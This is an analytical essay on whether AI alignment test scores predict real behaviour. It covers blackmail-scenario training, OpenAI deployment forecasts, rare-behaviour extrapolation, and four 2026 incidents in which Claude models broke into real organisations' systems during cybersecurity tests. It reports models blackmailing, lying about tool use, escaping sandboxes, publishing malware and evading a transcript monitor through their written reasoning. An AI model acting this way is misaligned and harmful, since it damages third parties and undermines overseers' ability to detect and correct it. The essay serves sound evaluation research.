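The advice data looked the least like the test, because in those conversations a user faces the dilemma and the model only talks about it, whereas in the test the model has to act. Most of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that rewriting, the rate was 19%.

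Kutasov and colleagues also ran automated audits, which cover a much wider range of situations than the test. Training on temptations similar to the test's nearly eliminated misbehavior on the test but did not reduce it in the audits. The model trained on advice had the best overall audit result. The benefit of training on temptations was also limited in a released model. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on staged temptations, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kinds of training.

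Training on temptations similar to those in the test improved the test score but not conduct outside the test. Aspirin once seemed to have a similar effect in diabetic eye disease, improving microaneurysms, the marker, but not the disease itself. The aspirin result may have been due to chance, but the change in the test score was too large for that explanation.

But the audits are staged too, so this compares a narrow marker with a broader one. It shows that the narrow score stopped reflecting the model's general behavior, but not that the advice data made Claude safer in real use.

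Other training also affected behavior in situations it didn't resemble. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well, then gave it ordinary chat training. Its blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents and stories. Few of the stories were related to blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behavior.

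Results like these may be the exception. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes on behalf of another Anthropic team that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It applies when a proxy used to work and optimizing it makes it less reliable. People often cite the law against any imperfect score, but a proxy can be weak even if nobody has optimized for it. Retinal thickness, for example, was a weak guide to acuity even though nobody had been designing drugs to exploit the gap between them.

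A simple model shows the difference. Suppose a model's test score has two parts:

score = general good conduct + habits that matter only on the test

Among models that nobody trained on the test, let the correlation between score and general conduct be ρ. If a developer picks a model whose score is k standard deviations above average, its expected conduct is better than average by:

ρ × k standard deviations

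Suppose, with invented numbers, that test scores have a correlation of 0.6 with conduct outside the tests, and a developer chooses a model that scores two standard deviations above average. The model's expected conduct is then 1.2 standard deviations above average, which is less than the score suggests but still an improvement. If the developer instead trains a model on the test until its score rises by the same amount, the whole gain may come from the part of the score unrelated to conduct, and conduct may not improve. The old correlation doesn't reveal this because it was measured on models that were trained differently.

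The remedies also differ. A weak proxy needs better measurement, such as more varied scenarios. A proxy that training has weakened may have been good before, and the remedy is to keep some tests out of training and compare the results. Kutasov and colleagues caught the problem this way.

Keeping the test cases out of the training data doesn't always make a score reliable. The same researchers tried many datasets and kept those that did well on the staged temptations, so the 1% for the advice data probably makes that data look slightly better than it is. The audits are better evidence for the advice data.

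The pressure on test scores is also growing because AI systems can now optimize for them. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of alignment failure, and found fixes for all ten without making the models less capable. Anthropic cautions that such evaluations are "only proxies for real-world misalignment", and it didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

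### Forecasts checked against real conversations

A developer can compare a test with real use by forecasting how often a behavior will occur before release, then counting how often it occurs afterwards. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described evaluations built from real users' conversations with ChatGPT. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues developed this into a forecasting method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and tested it on four releases in the GPT-5 series.

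To forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release, researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the rate of each kind is the forecast. After the release, the same checker grades real conversations with the new model.

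For GPT-5.4, the results included these rates per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehavior | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
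| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error across all its forecasts as a factor of 1.5. The forecast for lying about tools was impressive, since the rate tripled and the researchers predicted almost exactly that. The worst miss was calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had run a search. That forecast was about 21 times too low and in the wrong direction.

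Across three releases and 20 categories, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for assuming no change from the previous model.

A release decision depends more on what will change. For GPT-5.4, the correlation between forecast and actual changes is about 0.40, or 0.73 without calculator hacking. Both changes are measured from the same old rate, which tends to inflate these figures. So the forecasts contain information about changes, but with 20 categories, one bad miss has a large effect on the correlation.

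Williams and colleagues also compared their simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases where the rate of some type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the usual test 7 times. Three of the usual test's six misses were on extremism, where it couldn't rank the models because none had produced an unsafe reply. Without those three cases, the simulation was correct in nine of ten and the usual test in seven.

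Williams and colleagues registered their statistical comparisons in advance, which is rare in this field. The simulation did not significantly outperform the assumption of no change (P = 0.66). It did outperform the usual test (P = 0.047), but only after changes to the analysis. The forecasts they filed before the release gave P = 0.13 for this comparison. They then improved the simulation before looking at the outcomes, and after looking they corrected two errors that had both favored their own method. They therefore don't treat the final result as confirmatory.

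Much of the error seems fixable. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, the rates should have matched those in real use, but some were far off, partly because the simulation ran the model differently from the live product. They estimate that if the simulation had run the model exactly as the product does, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The simulation does avoid a common problem with staged tests, which is that models can recognize them as tests. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as evaluations, but at least 98.9% of the runs in every traditional test.

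Outsiders can use the method too, though less accurately. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent private data.

This is the best evidence so far that a test given before release can predict how a model behaves in use. But the outcome is one model's label on another's reply, and the same grader labels both the forecast and the real conversations. If it misses a kind of deception, it will miss it in both, and the forecast will look accurate. The grader also relies partly on the model's written reasoning to detect dishonesty. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. If other models develop the same way, this grading will get harder. Nobody followed up with the users to see whether a bad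 reply had hurt anyone.

### Forecasting behavior too rare to observe

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure misbehavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A widely used model answers far more messages than that, so misbehavior too rare for the simulation to measure will still happen.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a small test by replacing each pass or fail with a probability. A model that refuses a prompt once might still comply on one try in 10,000. The researchers estimate this probability for each prompt by sampling many replies or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful answer. They then look at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases.

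Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. A result from the statistics of extreme values suggests that, for large n:

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

The researchers find C and k from the ten riskiest prompts in the test, then extend the curve. Suppose Q is 0.01% for one prompt in 100 and 0.1% for one in 1,000 (invented figures). The negative logarithm falls from 9.21 to 6.91, or by a quarter. It should fall by another quarter with each further tenfold increase:

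- one prompt in 10,000: −ln Q ≈ 5.18, so Q ≈ 0.6%
- one prompt in 100,000: −ln Q ≈ 3.89, so Q ≈ 2%

This model might give no harmful answers in a test of 1,000 prompts, but its developer could still predict that one prompt in 100,000 would elicit one about 2% of the time.

A harmful answer that is very unlikely on any one prompt can also become likely over many prompts. If a model answers 100,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of drawing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 63%.

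To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and compared them with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to predict the result for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts instead of only the riskiest ones.

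Some forecasts were much further off. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), although the largest errors were for very small probabilities. Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would produce one exact harmful sentence. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers counted any answer that contained a key piece of information. They correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the riskiest prompt would work more than half the time.

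The researchers also applied the method to misaligned actions, using 100,000 different instructions that made a model an assistant for some job. The predicted probability that the model would make a power-seeking or similar choice was off by about five percentage points on average. But the model only picked between two written options, which may not reflect what it would do as an agent.

The method assumes that later prompts are of the same kind as those in the test. It can predict what happens when a million people ask similar questions, but not what happens in a situation that nobody thought to test.

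### Four incidents in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during its cybersecurity tests. In September, it added a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* and examined what had gone wrong.

In all four cases, a model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target as an exercise. The instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. As is standard in such tests, the models were also running without the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

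- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and real systems installed it. The model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence that they were real.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It recognized that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated organization's system, then stopped when it realized that the system was real. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it usually carried on, so the good ending may have been luck.
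- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after trying to abandon the task.

Anthropic found no sign that the models had pursued goals of their own or tried to hide what they did. It blamed recklessness in completing the task and reasoning biased toward whatever let the models continue.

Earlier tests had detected both faults in milder forms. For example, Claude Fable 5 had fixed prices in a business simulation after rationalizing the decision, and Claude Mythos Preview had taken reckless steps to find login details. But the company writes that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real.

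Earlier alignment tests did favor the version of Mythos 5 that was probably better aligned. Anthropic had trained two versions, and only the first was trained on tasks designed to teach the model to respect limits, such as accepting failure when a task is impossible. The second scored slightly worse on the tests, but the difference was no larger than the usual variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers it a mistake to have left out that training, which probably made Mythos 5 more misaligned than its other recent models.

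A small difference in score was a weak warning of a serious problem, but it would have been hard to act on at the time. A developer that rejected every model with a slightly worse score would often be reacting to noise.

### Tests built after the incidents

Anthropic then tested eight released models in simulations of the incidents. One simulation recreated the faulty exercise. Another gave models several kinds of programming tasks that they couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of a sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them.

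| Model | Involved in one of the four incidents | Severely harmful action in the faulty exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Yes | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes (an early version) | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | No | 33% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 27% | 70% |
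| Claude Sonnet 5 | No | 12% | 26% |

Mythos 5, whose incident Anthropic considers the most worrying, clearly stands out in the faulty exercise, which would have been a useful warning had it existed earlier. But Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, which were also involved in incidents, had lower rates in the exercise than four of the five models that weren't.

An AUROC makes the comparison easier. Pair each of the three models that were involved with each of the five that weren't, which gives 15 pairs. The involved model did worse in 7 of the 15 on the faulty exercise and in 12 of the 15 on the sandbox test:

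faulty exercise: 7/15 ≈ 0.47

sandbox test: 12/15 = 0.80

With only eight models, neither test's score is strong evidence. One test looks no better than guessing and the other looks fairly good, but a test with no connection to the incidents would still score 0.80 or higher one time in eight.

The absolute rates are also hard to interpret. The AI auditor that ran these scenarios tried to provoke bad behavior. Whenever a model took a severely harmful action in the faulty exercise, it had expressed the correct belief that at least part of the situation was fake.

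A third scenario imitated an attack that OpenAI's models had made on the AI platform Hugging Face earlier that summer. None of the eight Claude models carried out the attack, not even Mythos 5, which had already attacked real systems. A developer who had relied on that scenario alone would have seen a perfect score for Mythos 5.

Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring tools would have caught the first three incidents. These tools can detect or stop harm as it happens, but they don't predict how a model will behave. The filters on the public version of Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents. A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would probably have missed Mythos 5's actions. It flagged only about 1% of them, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as unreal. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. For the internal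 research model, however, the monitor detected the harm only because the model had written about it.

### Why the incidents can't validate a score

Real break-ins are much closer to the outcome that matters than any staged test. But validating a score requires knowing how often the outcome occurs at each score level, and four incidents can't provide that.

To begin with, nobody knows the right denominator. Anthropic's July review covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model might have reached the internet, and the three incidents it found involved six runs. A later search covered about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found seven harmful runs in all:

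141,000 / 6 ≈ 1 in 23,500

481 million / 7 ≈ 1 in 69 million

These rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000. Researchers instead need to know how many times each model faced an exercise it couldn't solve by permitted means, with an open connection and instructions saying there was none. Claude Sonnet 5 may have no incident because it is more careful, or because it never faced that situation.

The outcome is also open to interpretation. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, after further experiments, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and that it shouldn't have relied so heavily on what they wrote. A researcher counting cases of misalignment would have recorded a different result after this change.

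Safeguards have changed too. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is part of a wider response in which Anthropic secured its test environments and added monitors that halt a run if a model unexpectedly reaches the internet. If newer models cause no such incidents, the reason may be the improvement behind their better scores or the monitors. Effective monitors obscure the link between a model's score and the harm it does, much as rescue injections obscured the link between retinopathy and sight in Protocol W.

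Finally, the incidents aren't independent. One outside company built all four exercises, and four of the seven runs attempted the same exercise and attacked the same target. The models come from one developer and share much of their training. Establishing a trial-level association requires many separate trials, and these four incidents are closer to a single trial.

The new tests may also lose value as Anthropic uses them. They are now a standard part of its checks before release, and the company is expanding its training on impossible tasks, in which it rewards a model for stopping. This training is sensible and has already reduced biased reasoning in scenarios outside the training data. But the faulty exercise is an impossible task, so a future model could do well on it because it has learned to recognize such tasks, just as Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned to avoid blackmail in staged scenarios.

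There is one report of better scores leading to better conduct. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after several incidents, then wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong. It found that improving the model's results on those tests led to safer behavior in production. This is a claim about the effect of deliberately raising scores, but OpenAI also rebuilt its monitoring and changed the model's training in other ways, so the safer behavior can't be credited to the tests alone.

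A cleaner comparison would use two versions of a model that have the same safeguards and differ only in alignment training. The two versions of Mythos 5 came fairly close, although their training also treated unnecessary questions to users differently. Anthropic released only one, so nobody knows whether the other would have attacked real systems in the same exercise.
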